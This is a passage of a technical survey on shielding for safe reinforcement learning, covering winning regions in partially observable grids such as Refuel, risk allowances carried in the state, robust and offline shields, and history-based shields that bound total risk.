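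Guo and Wang handle noisy observations with a planner that limits the probability of failure for each fault that is still plausible. They tested it on computer network failures and on a MiniGrid robot with hidden damage. When they removed the actions that make one plan work for several faults, their main measure of success fell by 0.12 to 0.34. Replacing these actions with useless ones of the same cost had the same effect, so the benefit came from what the actions changed, not from having more actions to choose from.

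## The Refuel grid and other domains with limited sight

The battery shield in the previous section works for an agent that can read its charge. In a test grid called Refuel, a rover gets noisy readings of both its position and its battery, so it may not know where it is or how far it can still drive. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) tests a method for computing shields on Refuel and five other grids. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) then uses these shields to train learning agents in the same grids.

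### A rover with a noisy battery meter

The rover in Refuel has to cross a square grid from one corner to the opposite one and avoid an obstacle on the diagonal. Each move has an uncertain outcome and uses energy, but the rover can recharge fully at stations. A run ends when the rover hits the obstacle or its battery is empty. In the version for learning agents, the rover earns 10 points for arriving and loses none for moving or recharging. Neither paper states how likely each outcome of a move is, where the stations are or exactly how the sensors err, so a reader cannot rebuild the grid from the descriptions.

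Refuel has two size parameters, the grid's side length N and the battery's capacity E. The state includes the battery level, so there are N² × (E + 1) combinations of cell and level. That makes 324 for N = 6 and E = 8, and 392 for N = 7 and E = 7. The models have 270 and 302 states, presumably because some combinations cannot occur.

With N = 6, the far corner is ten single-cell moves away. If each move uses one unit, a full battery of eight units is not enough for the trip. Carr and colleagues note that the rover also needs favourable outcomes from its moves to arrive before the battery runs out. It may have to turn back to a station and try again several times.

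The other five grids limit the agent's sight in different ways.

| Grid | Task | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|
| Evade | reach a door without being caught by a faster robot | the cells within its view radius, or the whole grid if it scans instead of moving |
| Avoid | reach the opposite corner and keep away from robots that patrol fixed routes at uncertain speed | partial information about the robots' positions |
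| Intercept | catch a robot before it leaves through one of two exits | the cells within its view radius and a corridor in the centre |
| Obstacle | leave a maze of traps, with an uncertain start and moves of uncertain length | only whether its current cell is a trap or the exit |
| Rocks | bring a valuable rock to a drop-off zone and leave dangerous rocks alone | whether a rock is valuable, once it has sampled the rock from a neighbouring cell |

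### Winning regions

Junges and colleagues call a belief support winning if some policy that starts there reaches the goal with probability 1 and never enters a bad state. A winning region is a set of winning supports. As with the battery shield, only the possible outcomes matter, not their probabilities.

If a support is winning, so is every smaller support inside it, because the agent can follow the same plan while knowing more. A program therefore only has to store the winning supports that are not contained in larger ones. The union of two winning supports may not be winning. For example, with one unit of charge, the robot in the previous section's five-cell corridor can reach a charger if it knows whether it is in cell 1 or cell 3, but not otherwise.

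A model checker can find all winning supports by analysing an MDP whose states are belief supports, but this MDP is often far too large. The smaller Refuel grid has 5.6 × 10^14 possible supports, which is about 2^49. With only 36 observations, at least one must be shared by 44 to 49 of the 270 states. The larger grid has 32 more states but over 100,000 times as many supports. Junges and colleagues ran the model checker Storm on a compressed representation of the MDP for two sizes of each of the six grids. It finished on only three of the twelve within 15 minutes and 6 GB of memory.

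### Searching for one simple policy at a time

Many of these problems have simple solutions, even though the worst cases take exponential time. Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies (2015), in *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs*, therefore search directly for a policy with little or no memory. They hand the search to a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values satisfying a list of logical conditions. For a policy without memory, which chooses its actions from the current observation alone, the conditions are as follows:

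- the policy picks at least one action for every observation;
- if the policy can reach a state, it can also reach every possible outcome of the actions it picks there;
- it cannot reach a bad state;
- from every state it can reach, some sequence of possible outcomes leads to the goal.

As with the robot that keeps returning to its charger, the last condition is enough for success with probability 1.

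This method finds one policy for one starting point, and the user has to guess in advance how much memory the policy needs and how long the path to the goal may be. Junges and colleagues remove these restrictions by searching repeatedly and reusing earlier policies as "shortcuts". Their example is a small maze:

| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | wall | 7 | wall | 8 |
| trap | wall | goal | wall | trap |

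The agent sees only the directions in which it can move, so cells 6, 7 and 8 look the same. It must go south from cell 7 but north from cells 6 and 8, and no policy without memory can do both. However, there is a winning policy without memory from the top row, in which the agent moves towards cell 3 and then goes south twice. Cells 2 and 4 look the same, so it picks east or west at random there until it arrives at cell 3. Once the solver has found this policy, it can also solve the problem for cells 6 and 8. The agent goes north from those cells and then takes the shortcut, which means switching to the policy for the top row.

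The full search goes like this:

1. Start with a region that contains only the goal.
2. Ask the solver for a policy that wins from at least one support outside the region. The policy may switch to any policy found earlier.
3. Add the new winning supports to the region, and return to step 2 until the solver finds nothing more.

The region is valid after every round, so a designer can stop the search early. For the smaller Refuel grid, a search that stopped as soon as it had a policy for the starting position took 2 seconds and found 8.4 million winning supports. The full search took 6 seconds and found about 14,000 times as many, and this larger region gives the agent more freedom.

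| Grid and parameters | States | Belief supports | Winning supports found | Time for full search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuel, side 6, battery 8 | 270 | 5.6 × 10^14 | 1.2 × 10^11 | 6 s |
| Refuel, side 7, battery 7 | 302 | 7.4 × 10^19 | 2.1 × 10^8 | 3 s |
| Evade, side 6, view 2 | 4,232 | 1.1 × 10^8 | 1.0 × 10^8 | 142 s |
| Evade, side 7, view 2 | 8,108 | 4.4 × 10^11 | 4.2 × 10^11 | 613 s |
| Avoid, side 6, view 3 | 5,976 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 167 s |
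| Avoid, side 7, view 4 | 13,021 | 2.9 × 10^17 | 2.9 × 10^17 | 745 s |
| Intercept, side 7, view 1 | 4,705 | 6.4 × 10^10 | 9.2 × 10^4 | 116 s |
| Intercept, side 7, view 2 | 4,705 | 2.7 × 10^9 | 2.9 × 10^4 | 86 s |
| Obstacle, side 6 | 37 | 1.1 × 10^9 | 4.1 × 10^7 | 2 s |
| Obstacle, side 8 | 65 | 2.9 × 10^17 | 3.8 × 10^14 | 30 s |
| Rocks, side 4 | 331 | 3.5 × 10^5 | 3.5 × 10^5 | 19 s |
| Rocks, side 6 | 816 | 7.7 × 10^25 | 7.7 × 10^25 | 753 s |

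(The appendix by Carr and colleagues lists a side of 6 for Rocks and 100 for Avoid, but the state counts beside them are those of sides 4 and 6.)

The two versions of Intercept have the same number of states, but an agent that sees further has fewer possible supports, and the search is faster. For comparison, Junges and colleagues ran the single search of Chatterjee and colleagues. With two memory states and paths of up to 30 steps, it found policies in four of the twelve grids. With settings tuned by hand for each grid, it found policies in eleven, sometimes faster than the repeated search.

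The repeated search may miss winning supports that require more complicated policies. Junges and colleagues report that it found the complete region in their tests, but they have no proof that it always does. A shield built from an incomplete region is still safe, though it may block harmless actions. The battery shield of Ajdarów and colleagues is exact, so it does not have this problem.

### From a region to a shield

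The shield tracks the agent's belief support and allows an action only if every possible resulting support lies in the winning region. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* gives an example on a slippery road, where a robot moves one cell with probability 0.8 and two cells with probability 0.2. The robot is in column 2 or 3 of the top row, and column 5 contains an obstacle. Moving east could take it to column 3, 4 or 5, so the shield blocks the move.

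To keep the goal reachable, the region must be "productive", meaning that from every support in it, some path to the goal stays inside the region. The agent then reaches the goal with probability 1 if its policy is fair, which means that it keeps trying every allowed action in any situation that recurs forever. A learning agent is fair if it picks each allowed action with positive probability, but it may not be if it always takes the action it currently rates highest.

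### Training with a shield, a state estimator or both

A shield for a POMDP contains knowledge of both where the agent may be and which actions are safe there. To separate the effects of the two, Carr and colleagues trained some agents on the observations alone and others on the belief support, supplied by a program called a state estimator. They trained each kind of agent with and without a shield. They used five deep learning algorithms: DQN, its variant DDQN, PPO, SAC with a memory component, and REINFORCE. Most of the detailed results concern REINFORCE, which updates its policy after complete episodes.

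Without a shield, these agents violated the safety rules in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes (63%), and they continued to violate them after training. Shielded agents never violated the rules.

The state estimator sped up learning in some grids, but the shield helped more. In Obstacle, a shielded agent needed about 2,000 episodes to learn a good policy from the observations alone, but learned quickly when it also received the belief support. Even when an unshielded agent received the observation, the belief support and the list of actions that a shield would have allowed, it could still choose other actions and did much worse.

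A learned policy can take dangerous actions because it weighs all the places where the agent might be. At one point in Obstacle, an unshielded DQN agent estimated the value of going south at 784 and of going west at 733. Going south was much better from some of the cells where it might have been but risked a trap from others. The agent went south twice and hit a trap, losing 1,000 points.

Shields also improved rewards by changing what the agents experienced early in training. An agent moving at random through Obstacle hit a trap 95% of the time, after about 12 steps on average. With a shield, it reached the exit after about 47 steps on average, so even an untrained agent collected the reward. In Avoid, unshielded agents learned to stay in their corner, where the other robots could not reach them. They lost 1 point per step, or 100 per episode, whereas the best policy earns 991.

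In Evade, the shield made little difference to the reward. A random agent rarely reached the door, succeeding in about 1% of episodes without a shield and 8% with one. Carr and colleagues explain that the shield seldom restricts the agent in this grid, and the collisions it prevents are very unlikely anyway. This fits the table above, in which over 90% of the supports in Evade are winning, compared with about 4% in the smaller Obstacle grid. These shares are only a rough guide to how often a shield intervenes, because many supports may never occur in a run.

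When the agents could see the true state, REINFORCE quickly learned an optimal policy in all six grids, even without a shield. The difficulty therefore came from limited sight rather than from the grids, which are small.

### When caution makes the rover late

In Refuel, a shield can lower the reward if the episodes are short. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding for POMDPs*, an earlier draft of the study by Carr, Jansen and colleagues, tested episode limits of 13, 25, 50 and 150 steps. An unshielded rover often reached the goal in under 13 steps by driving on, which worked if its moves turned out favourably, but it sometimes ran out of energy. The shield made the rover turn back and recharge before it got too far from a station, so it never reached the goal within 13 steps. In longer episodes, the shielded rover had time for several attempts and learned a policy close to the best one.

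The shield's guarantee sets no limit on the number of steps. Carr and colleagues point out that a designer can compute shields for goals with a deadline. But if a deadline leaves too little time for a safe trip, no policy is winning, so the shield has no actions to allow.

### Removing the shield during training

A designer may want to remove a shield that is too strict, or to analyse the trained neural network without it. Carr and colleagues tested two ways of removing the shield after the first 1,000 of 5,000 training episodes. They either switched it off at once or applied it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. The gradual method lets the agent occasionally try an action the shield would block and experience the penalty, while the shield still prevents most accidents.

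| Use of the shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| never | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| throughout | 0 | 0 |
| switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| phased out | 27 | 5 |

The figures are averages over the six grids. After the sudden switch-off, agents violated the rules in almost half of the remaining 4,000 training episodes. They had learned to choose well among the allowed actions, but not to avoid the others. Agents whose shield was phased out earned about as much reward as agents that kept it, and rarely had accidents.

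The agents still had some violations, so phasing out a shield suits tasks where a violation is unfortunate but not critical. The averages also don't show any differences between the grids. In Evade, for instance, an agent can go without its shield with little harm because dangerous actions there rarely end badly.

### Shielding a planner, room by room

*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* uses winning regions with POMCP, the tree-search planner from the previous section. It compares four variants, which combine two ways of checking actions with two ways of computing the region.

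"Prior pruning" checks only the action the agent is about to take. Before the search starts, the program simulates each action from every state in its sample of possible current states, and removes the action if the resulting support is outside the winning region. "On-the-fly backtracking" also checks every action during the simulations, and cuts off a branch as soon as it leaves the region. This method therefore estimates cost and reward from safe futures, and it generally achieved a higher expected return than prior pruning. In the experiments, both methods took about as long per decision as unshielded POMCP, which did not completely avoid unsafe states.

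Both checks rely on samples, so they can miss rare outcomes. If a move leads to an obstacle with probability 0.001, there is a 37% chance that a thousand simulations of that move will never reach the obstacle. The paper acknowledges this problem for prior pruning and states that pruning is safe with a large enough sample. It describes backtracking as safe without this condition, but backtracking can only react to outcomes that the simulations produce. The battery shield of Ajdarów and colleagues avoids the problem by computing the exact belief support.

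The two ways of computing the region differ in how much of the map they consider at once. A centralised shield uses one region for the whole POMDP. A factored shield splits the POMDP into smaller ones, such as the four rooms of a 6 by 6 grid, and computes a region for each:

1. The model of each room contains its own cells and any cells outside it where a move from the room may end. A run in this model stops when the robot leaves the room.
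2. The program first computes the winning region of the room that contains the goal.
3. In each neighbouring room, it treats the exits that lead into this winning region as goals, and computes the room's own region.
4. It passes the results on to further rooms in the same way.

The first room in the example has nine cells, and the agent can land in four cells outside it. These 13 cells have 8,191 non-empty subsets, whereas the 36 cells of the whole grid have about 69 billion. Factored shields therefore worked on larger problems than centralised shields did, but they need a map that splits naturally into parts with few connections between them.

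*Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* applies a similar idea to learning agents. It reports shields for environments a hundred times larger than other model-based methods could handle. Besides splitting the map, it suggests separating the agent's position from that of a moving obstacle, or fuel tracking from collision avoidance. In a grid like Refuel, separating fuel from collisions can leave the rover without any allowed move. If the only station within range lies behind the obstacle, the fuel shield may allow only the direct route, and the collision shield may block it. A shield for the combined problem would have kept the rover from reaching that position.

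Precomputing winning regions also requires knowing how other agents may move. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* instead predicts their paths before each decision, puts a margin of error around the predictions and computes new winning regions for each of the next few steps. Safety then depends on how often the other agents stay within those margins.

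### The right transitions and a goal within reach

Like other shields that allow no risk, those of Junges and colleagues need a list of the possible transitions but not their probabilities. If the agent only has to avoid bad states, the list may contain extra transitions. If the agent must also reach its goal, Carr and colleagues require the list to match the environment's transitions exactly.

In Refuel, for example, suppose the model includes a lucky slide that carries the rover towards its goal, but the real ground is too rough for sliding. If the rover can reach the goal only with this slide, it will set out, turn back and recharge forever. It stays safe, but the guarantee that it will eventually arrive is false.

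The method also covers only tasks that some policy can complete with probability 1 and without risk, which excludes the rover's trip in the corridor from the first section. Refuel is solvable only because the rover can return to a station after every unlucky move.

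## Carrying a risk allowance in the state

A shield that allows no risk cannot let the rover take the corridor described in the first section, and one that only limits the risk of each action lets small risks add up. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid both problems by adding to the state the highest probability of failure the agent is still allowed from that point on. They call this number a "safety level", but "risk allowance" is clearer because a higher value permits more danger.

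### How the agent divides its allowance

Each state of the extended model is a pair (s, q), where s is an ordinary state and q is the allowance. A run starts with q = ν. At each step, the agent chooses an action, or a probability x(a) for each action a. It also sets a new allowance r(s′) for every state s′ where it may land. The shield accepts this choice under two conditions:

1. On average, the new allowances do not exceed the current one: Σ x(a) · P(s, a, s′) · r(s′) ≤ q, summed over all actions a and next states s′.
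2. No state receives less than its minimal risk: r(s′) ≥ V_min(s′).

A 10% chance of landing in a bad state therefore uses up 0.1 of the allowance.

On the slippery grid with ν = 0.2, an agent that goes east from the start still has its whole allowance of 0.2 when it reaches the first ice cell. If it goes east again, it falls into the pit with probability 0.1, so the first condition becomes 0.9 · r(ice 2) + 0.1 · 1 ≤ 0.2. The allowance at the second ice cell can therefore be at most 0.111. This exceeds that cell's minimal risk of 0.1, so the shield accepts the move. After another move over the ice, the agent has at most (0.111 − 0.1) / 0.9 = 0.012 left. That is enough to continue to the goal, but not to turn back to the first ice cell, which needs 0.1.

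The same calculation solves the problem of the three-state chain, where a limit on each action had to allow both risky actions or neither. With ν = 0.2, the agent can take a risky action, which needs 0.19, in whichever state it prefers. If it takes the first one, it has 0.111 left, too little to choose the second outright.

An agent whose allowance is too small to choose an action outright can still take it with some probability. For example, an agent with an allowance of 0.15 on the first ice cell can't go east with certainty, because that needs 0.19. Going north needs only 0.1, so the agent may go east with probability 5/9 and north with probability 4/9, because 5/9 × 0.19 + 4/9 × 0.1 = 0.15. In the implementation, the agent gives a first and a second choice. If only the first is too risky, the program mixes the two and gives the first as much probability as the allowance permits.

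An example from Heck and colleagues shows why the agent has to divide its allowance before it knows the outcome. A fair coin sends the agent into one of two rooms, each with a safe action and one that always leads to disaster, and ν is 0.5. A plan can safely include the disastrous action in one room but not in both. If the agent chooses that action in the first room, a shield can't determine which plan it is following, and a shield that adds up incurred risk along the history needs an assumption about the other room. This is why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive in this MDP.

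In the extended model, the agent must choose the rooms' risk allowances before the coin lands. It can choose 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 0.5 each, but not 1 and 1. The impossibility proof does not apply to this model because it covers only shields whose only inputs are the run so far and the proposed action.

### Why every policy meets the limit

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every memoryless policy in the extended model has a probability of at most ν of ever reaching a bad state. The proof shows by induction that from any pair (s, q), the probability of reaching a bad state within n steps is at most q:

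- For n = 0, this probability is 0 in a safe state. In a bad state it is 1, but so is the allowance.
- If the claim holds for n steps, the probability for n + 1 steps is the average of the n-step probabilities from the next states. This is at most the average of their allowances, which the first condition limits to q.

As n grows, these probabilities approach the probability of ever reaching a bad state, so that probability is also at most q. At the start, q equals ν.

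The proof does not depend on how well the agent has learned, so the limit also holds during training. But the limit applies to each episode separately, so with ν = 0.05, a training run of 1,000 episodes may contain up to 50 accidents on average.

The second condition ensures that the agent always has an acceptable action, because it can take the safest one and assign each next state exactly its minimal risk. In practice, a program only approximates V_min, and an estimate that is too low could leave the agent without an acceptable action. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use an upper bound β, chosen so that in every state some action keeps the average of β over the next states at or below the value of β in the current state.

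With the exact V_min, the best policy in the extended model earns as much reward as the best safe policy in the original one. With an upper bound β, the reward approaches this optimum as β approaches V_min, provided some policy has a risk strictly below ν.

### What the method gains and what it costs

Linear programming, a general method for optimising under linear constraints, can also find the best safe policy, but it must handle safety and rewards in one calculation. With the shield, a program first computes β from the safety-relevant part of the model, and the agent then learns about rewards by trial and error. In Pac-Man, the safety-relevant part again leaves out the coins. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues argue that this separation makes their method scale better, but their experiments do not compare it with linear programming.

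In exchange, the agent has to learn in a larger model. The allowance can take any value between β(s) and 1, so even a grid of 81 cells has infinitely many extended states, and the agent can't learn a separate value for each. It also has to choose an allowance for every possible next state. On a grid where a move may go in any of four directions, each decision therefore includes up to four extra numbers. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues warn that this may slow learning.

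### Bombs, lava and Pac-Man

The experiments used four kinds of environment. In the bomb and lava grids, a move sometimes goes in one of the three unintended directions.

| Environment | States | Unintended moves | ν | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 462 | none | 0.001 | 40 |
| Bombs, 9 × 9 | 81 | 10% | 0.05 | 100 |
| Bombs, 15 × 15 | 900 | 10% | 0.05 | 250 |
| Bridge over lava, 20 × 20, two maps | 400 each | 4% | 0.01 | 600 |
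| Pac-Man, 15 × 19, one ghost | over 100,000 | none | 0.01 | 1,000 |

In media streaming, the agent keeps a data buffer from running empty and may use its fast refill at most 20 times. The smaller bomb grid resembles the one by Alshiekh and colleagues, but here the agent fails as soon as it touches a bomb.

The shielded agent learned with PPO. The experiments compared it with plain PPO and with two methods that learn to respect a safety limit from experience. PPO-Lagrangian adds an adjustable penalty for violations, and CPO restricts each policy update.

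The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training in every environment. In the bomb and lava grids, its reward reached or almost reached the maximum of 1. It usually learned slightly more slowly than plain PPO, and much more slowly in the lava grids. There, plain PPO immediately learned to walk straight ahead despite the lava, while the shielded agent had to find the bridge or the way round. The shielded agent needed at most 100,000 steps in every environment.

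PPO-Lagrangian and CPO seemed to learn the safety limit but earned much less reward than the shielded agent. To check whether the strict limits caused this, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues raised ν to 0.5 and averaged the results of three runs. CPO then found roughly the best policy in the small bomb grid and in media streaming, though much more slowly than the shielded agent. PPO-Lagrangian did not converge in either environment, and neither method converged within a million steps in the larger bomb grid or the lava grids.

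The comparison favours the shield because its designer supplies the transition probabilities that matter for safety, while the other two methods have to learn about danger by experiencing it. The results therefore show how useful this knowledge is, but they are weaker evidence of how the methods would compare if all of them had it.

### Dividing an allowance when the probabilities are uncertain

In their later work on robust shielding, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues combine the allowance with intervals for the transition probabilities. The average of the new allowances must not exceed the current allowance, even under the worst probabilities in the intervals.

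This increases the allowance that an uneven division requires. Suppose the coin in the earlier example sends the agent left with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. Allowances of 1 on the left and 0 on the right then require 0.6 in the worst case, more than the 0.5 available. With 0 on the right, the left room can receive at most 0.5 / 0.6 ≈ 0.83. Allowances of 0.5 for each room still require 0.5, whatever the coin's true bias.

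If the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy that the shield accepts meets the limit ν in the true MDP.

Samples alone can't prove that a transition is impossible, because an unseen transition may just be rare. The designer must either know which transitions exist or assume a smallest probability that any transition can have. For example, if this minimum is 0.05 and the lower ends of the intervals for the observed transitions add up to more than 0.95, less than 0.05 is left, so no other transition can exist. The experiments tested both options on media streaming, bomb grids and Pac-Man. Without a list of possible transitions, the program needed a minimum number of samples for each action before it could build a shield.

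### Building a shield from a fixed data set

The robust shields above rely on a simulator that can supply more samples for any state and action. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has only a fixed set of recorded runs. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) builds a shield from such runs, assuming that the designer knows the unsafe states, the target states and which transitions are possible.

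Their program estimates each transition probability from the data and puts a margin around it. If an action occurs N times in a state, the margin is

√( ln(2 / δ_T) / (2N) )

where δ_T is the permitted chance that this particular interval misses the true value. The program obtains δ_T by dividing the total permitted chance, 0.1 in the experiments, by the number of transitions. For an 8 by 8 grid with four actions and three outcomes each, there are 768 transitions, so δ_T is 0.00013. The margin is then 0.22 after 100 observations and 0.022 after 10,000.

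The shield blocks an action if its risk of failure exceeds a limit θ under the worst probabilities in the intervals. Never reaching the target also counts as failure. With at least 90% confidence, every action the shield allows has a true action risk of at most θ.

Galesloot and colleagues leave out past risk to keep the calculation manageable, so their states carry no allowance, and θ limits the risk of each action rather than of the whole run. The guarantee also requires every state to have at least one action within the limit. If a state has none, the program allows the action with the lowest worst-case risk and any others close to it. States are most likely to lack such an action when there is little data. On the 8 by 8 grid, an action with only four observations has a margin above 1, so its intervals rule out almost nothing.

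Galesloot and colleagues combine the shield with two algorithms for safe policy improvement, which start from the policy that produced the data and try to improve on it. SPIBB changes that policy only for actions that occur often enough in the data, while DUIPI lowers the estimated value of actions whose outcomes are uncertain. The shield restricts both the original policy and the changes to it.

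| Environment | States | θ |
|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs with five traps | 50 | 0.2 |
| Wet Chicken, a boat above a waterfall on a 5 × 5 grid | 26 | 0.2 |
| Frozen Lake, a slippery 8 × 8 grid with holes | 64 | 0.2 |
| Pac-Man, a 7 × 7 maze with two ghosts | 117,649 | 0.01 |

Each experiment had 1,000 runs. With small data sets, the shielded algorithms generally earned more reward than the unshielded ones, both on average and in the worst ten runs. With large data sets, the difference mostly disappeared. The effect was greatest in Pac-Man, where the average of the worst ten shielded runs was higher than the average of all unshielded runs for every data set size. In Frozen Lake with little data, the shielded policies avoided the holes but did not reach the goal, while the unshielded ones failed at both.

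In some environments, the shielded version of the original policy got worse as the data set grew. More data narrowed the intervals and so lowered the worst-case risks, which brought more actions within the fixed limit, including some poor ones.

The experiments measure safety only through the reward. Unsafe states have negative rewards and all others have rewards of zero or more, so a policy with a negative average must sometimes fail. But a policy with a positive average may also fail. If reaching the goal earns 1 point and falling into a hole loses 1, a policy that falls into a hole in 10% of runs and reaches the goal in the rest still averages 0.8. The results support the claim that the shield reduces failures, but they do not test whether the risk stays below θ.

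### How an allowance differs from a battery

Like a battery level, a risk allowance changes along the path and determines which actions the agent can still take. The rover from the first section, three cells from its goal with six units of charge, shows how the two differ. With ν = 0.05, its situation after one attempt to move is as follows.

| Outcome | Probability | Units left | Minimal risk | Largest possible allowance |
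|---|---|---|---|---|
| wheels grip | 0.8 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.048 |
| wheels spin | 0.2 | 5 | 0.058 | 0.223 |

The attempt uses one unit of charge whatever happens, and the rover can't shift charge from one possible outcome to another, as it can with its risk allowance. If it gives the first outcome only the minimum, the second can receive 0.223, more than four times the rover's previous allowance. After a spin, the rover could then use another unit on a detour, which would raise its risk to 0.181, still within the allowance.

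The whole trip has a risk of only 0.017, but an allowance that stayed at 0.05 unless the rover took a wrong turn would forbid it, because the minimal risk after a spin is 0.058. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) makes the same point about Sauté RL, which adds a remaining safety budget to the state and deducts costs from it along the path. In the paper's example, the budget is 0.5 and the best policy chooses between two actions with equal probability. The policy's expected cost is exactly 0.5, but one of its paths costs more, so requiring every path to stay within the budget rules out the policy.

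*ProSh* also divides its budget among possible futures, but limits an expected cost instead of a probability. It does not need a model, because the agent learns to estimate future costs from experience. The limit on cost during training depends on how accurate these estimates are.

A battery shield that allows no risk is designed for the worst outcome, so it can be built without knowing how likely each outcome is. A risk allowance only has to cover the average over outcomes, so it depends on their probabilities. If the wheels spin more often than the model predicts, the allowance will be wrong and no instrument on the rover will detect the error, although the rover can still read its true charge from a meter.

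Unlike a battery, a risk allowance can't be recharged. It can rise after one outcome only if it falls after another, and its average over the possible outcomes never increases. Recharging in time can keep a robot's battery from running out on an endless patrol, but if every lap carries an unavoidable risk of at least 0.001, no risk allowance below 1 is enough.

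## Shields that use the history to keep total risk under a limit

The risk allowance in the previous section works because the agent specifies, before each move, how much risk to keep for every place where it may land. Most agents propose only an action, or a probability for each action. Heck and colleagues examine how much a shield can guarantee if it receives only this proposal and the history of the run. They prove that such a shield can't be both safe and fully permissive, and then construct shields that keep the total risk within ν and still allow some risky actions.

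### A shield as a function of the history

In this framework, a choice is a probability distribution over the available actions. For example, an agent that is certain to go east makes a choice that gives east probability 1. A history lists everything from the start of the run to the current state: the states, the choices and the actions drawn from those choices. A shield is a function that takes a history and a proposed choice and returns the choice the agent will carry out.

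The history has to contain the choices as well as the actions. In the three-state chain from the section on action risks, the first two states each offer a safe action and a risky one, which causes a disaster with probability 0.1. An agent that takes each risky action with probability 0.5 has a total risk of 0.188, while one that always takes both has a total risk of 0.271. Either agent may take both risky actions, so the actions alone are not enough to identify the policy. With ν = 0.2, a good shield would leave the first agent alone and restrict the second.

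Applying the shield at every step turns any policy into a shielded policy. The shield allows a policy if it never changes any of that policy's choices. Heck and colleagues use these terms to define the two properties that a designer would like to have:

- **Strong safety:** whatever policy the agent follows, the shielded policy has a total risk of at most ν.
- **Strong permissiveness:** the shield allows every policy whose total risk is at most ν.

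Alshiekh and colleagues call these properties correctness and minimal interference. Their definition of correctness also requires the shield to offer at least one action at every step. The shields in this section do this because they always allow the safest actions, whose risk equals V_min. When they block a choice, they replace it with one of these actions. The theory assumes that V_min at the start is at most ν, because otherwise no policy is safe.

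### Why no shield has both properties

The proof uses the two rooms from the previous section. A fair coin sends the agent left or right, each room has a safe action and a fatal one, and ν is 0.5. Three policies are enough:

| Policy | In the left room | In the right room | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | fatal | safe | 0.5 |
| B | safe | fatal | 0.5 |
| C | fatal | fatal | 1 |

A strongly permissive shield must allow policies A and B, so it leaves the fatal action unchanged in the left room under A and in the right room under B. When the agent follows policy C, the shield receives the same history and proposed choice as under A in the left room, and as under B in the right room. It therefore leaves the fatal action unchanged in both rooms. Policy C passes through unchanged with a total risk of 1, so the shield is not strongly safe.

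Adding one random step before the coin extends the proof to any other threshold strictly between 0 and 1. With ν = 0.1, for example, this step could lead to disaster with probability 0.05, to the coin with probability 0.1 and to safety with probability 0.85. The total risk is then 0.05 plus a tenth of the risk after the coin. This total is at most 0.1 exactly when the risk after the coin is at most 0.5, so the same three policies prove this case too.

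The proof relies on a property that Heck and colleagues call history mixing. A shield that allows a set of policies also allows every policy whose behaviour in each run matches one of them. Policy C is such a mixture of A and B. When ν is 0, mixing is safe because a safe policy takes no risk in any run, so a mixture of safe policies takes none either. When ν is positive, two safe policies may each take all the permitted risk in a different place, and their mixture then takes twice the permitted risk.

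The theorem does not apply to the risk allowances of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, because in their method the agent also sends the shield its division of the risk between the rooms before the coin lands.

### Adding up the risk of a run

Without this extra information, a shield can still keep an account of the risks in the current run. At each step, the extra risk of a choice is the difference between its action risk and V_min. If the choice mixes several actions, its action risk is the average of theirs. Heck and colleagues define the incurred risk as

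incurred risk = Σ Pr(reaching s_k by this path) · ( Q_min(s_k, d_k) − V_min(s_k) )

summed over all steps of the run so far, where s_k is the state at step k and d_k is the choice made there. The last step in the sum is the one the agent is proposing. The first factor is the probability of the path up to that point, given the choices along it. An extra risk of 0.1 in a place that the agent reaches with probability 0.5 adds only 0.05 to the total.

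The "optimistic shield" assumes that the agent makes these choices on this path and acts as safely as possible in every other situation. The total risk of this policy is the incurred risk plus V_min at the start, so the shield allows a choice if the incurred risk is at most ν − V_min(start).

On the slippery grid from the first section, V_min is 0 at the start. With ν = 0.2, the agent may therefore incur a risk of up to 0.2. Suppose it keeps stepping onto the first ice cell and back:

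| Proposed move | Probability of the path so far | Extra risk | Incurred risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| east from the start | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| west from the ice | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| east, second time | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| west, second time | 0.9 | 0 | 0.19 |
| east, third time | 0.81 | 0.1 | 0.271 |

The shield blocks the third trip, which a limit of 0.1 on each action's risk would have allowed. The optimistic shield also lets the agent walk straight across the ice, at a total risk of 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19.

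### Adding up the safety of a run

The "pessimistic shield" makes the opposite assumption about everything outside the current path. It needs two more quantities. V_max(s) is the highest probability with which any policy reaches a bad state from s, and Q_max(s, a) is the same probability if the agent takes action a first. The incurred safety is

incurred safety = Σ Pr(reaching s_k by this path) · ( V_max(s_k) − Q_max(s_k, d_k) )

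The incurred safety measures how much danger the agent has already ruled out by its choices. Subtracting it from V_max(start) gives the total risk of a policy that makes these choices on this path and acts as dangerously as possible everywhere else, including later in the same run. The pessimistic shield allows a choice if the incurred safety is at least V_max(start) − ν.

Heck and colleagues compare the two shields on the three-state chain with ν = 0.2. V_min is 0.1 in all three states, while V_max is 0.271, 0.19 and 0.1. In the first state, the agent proposes to take the risky action with probability 0.5 and the safe one otherwise.

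For the optimistic shield, the action risks are 0.19 and 0.1, so the incurred risk is 0.5 × 0.19 + 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.045. The margin is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so the shield allows the choice.

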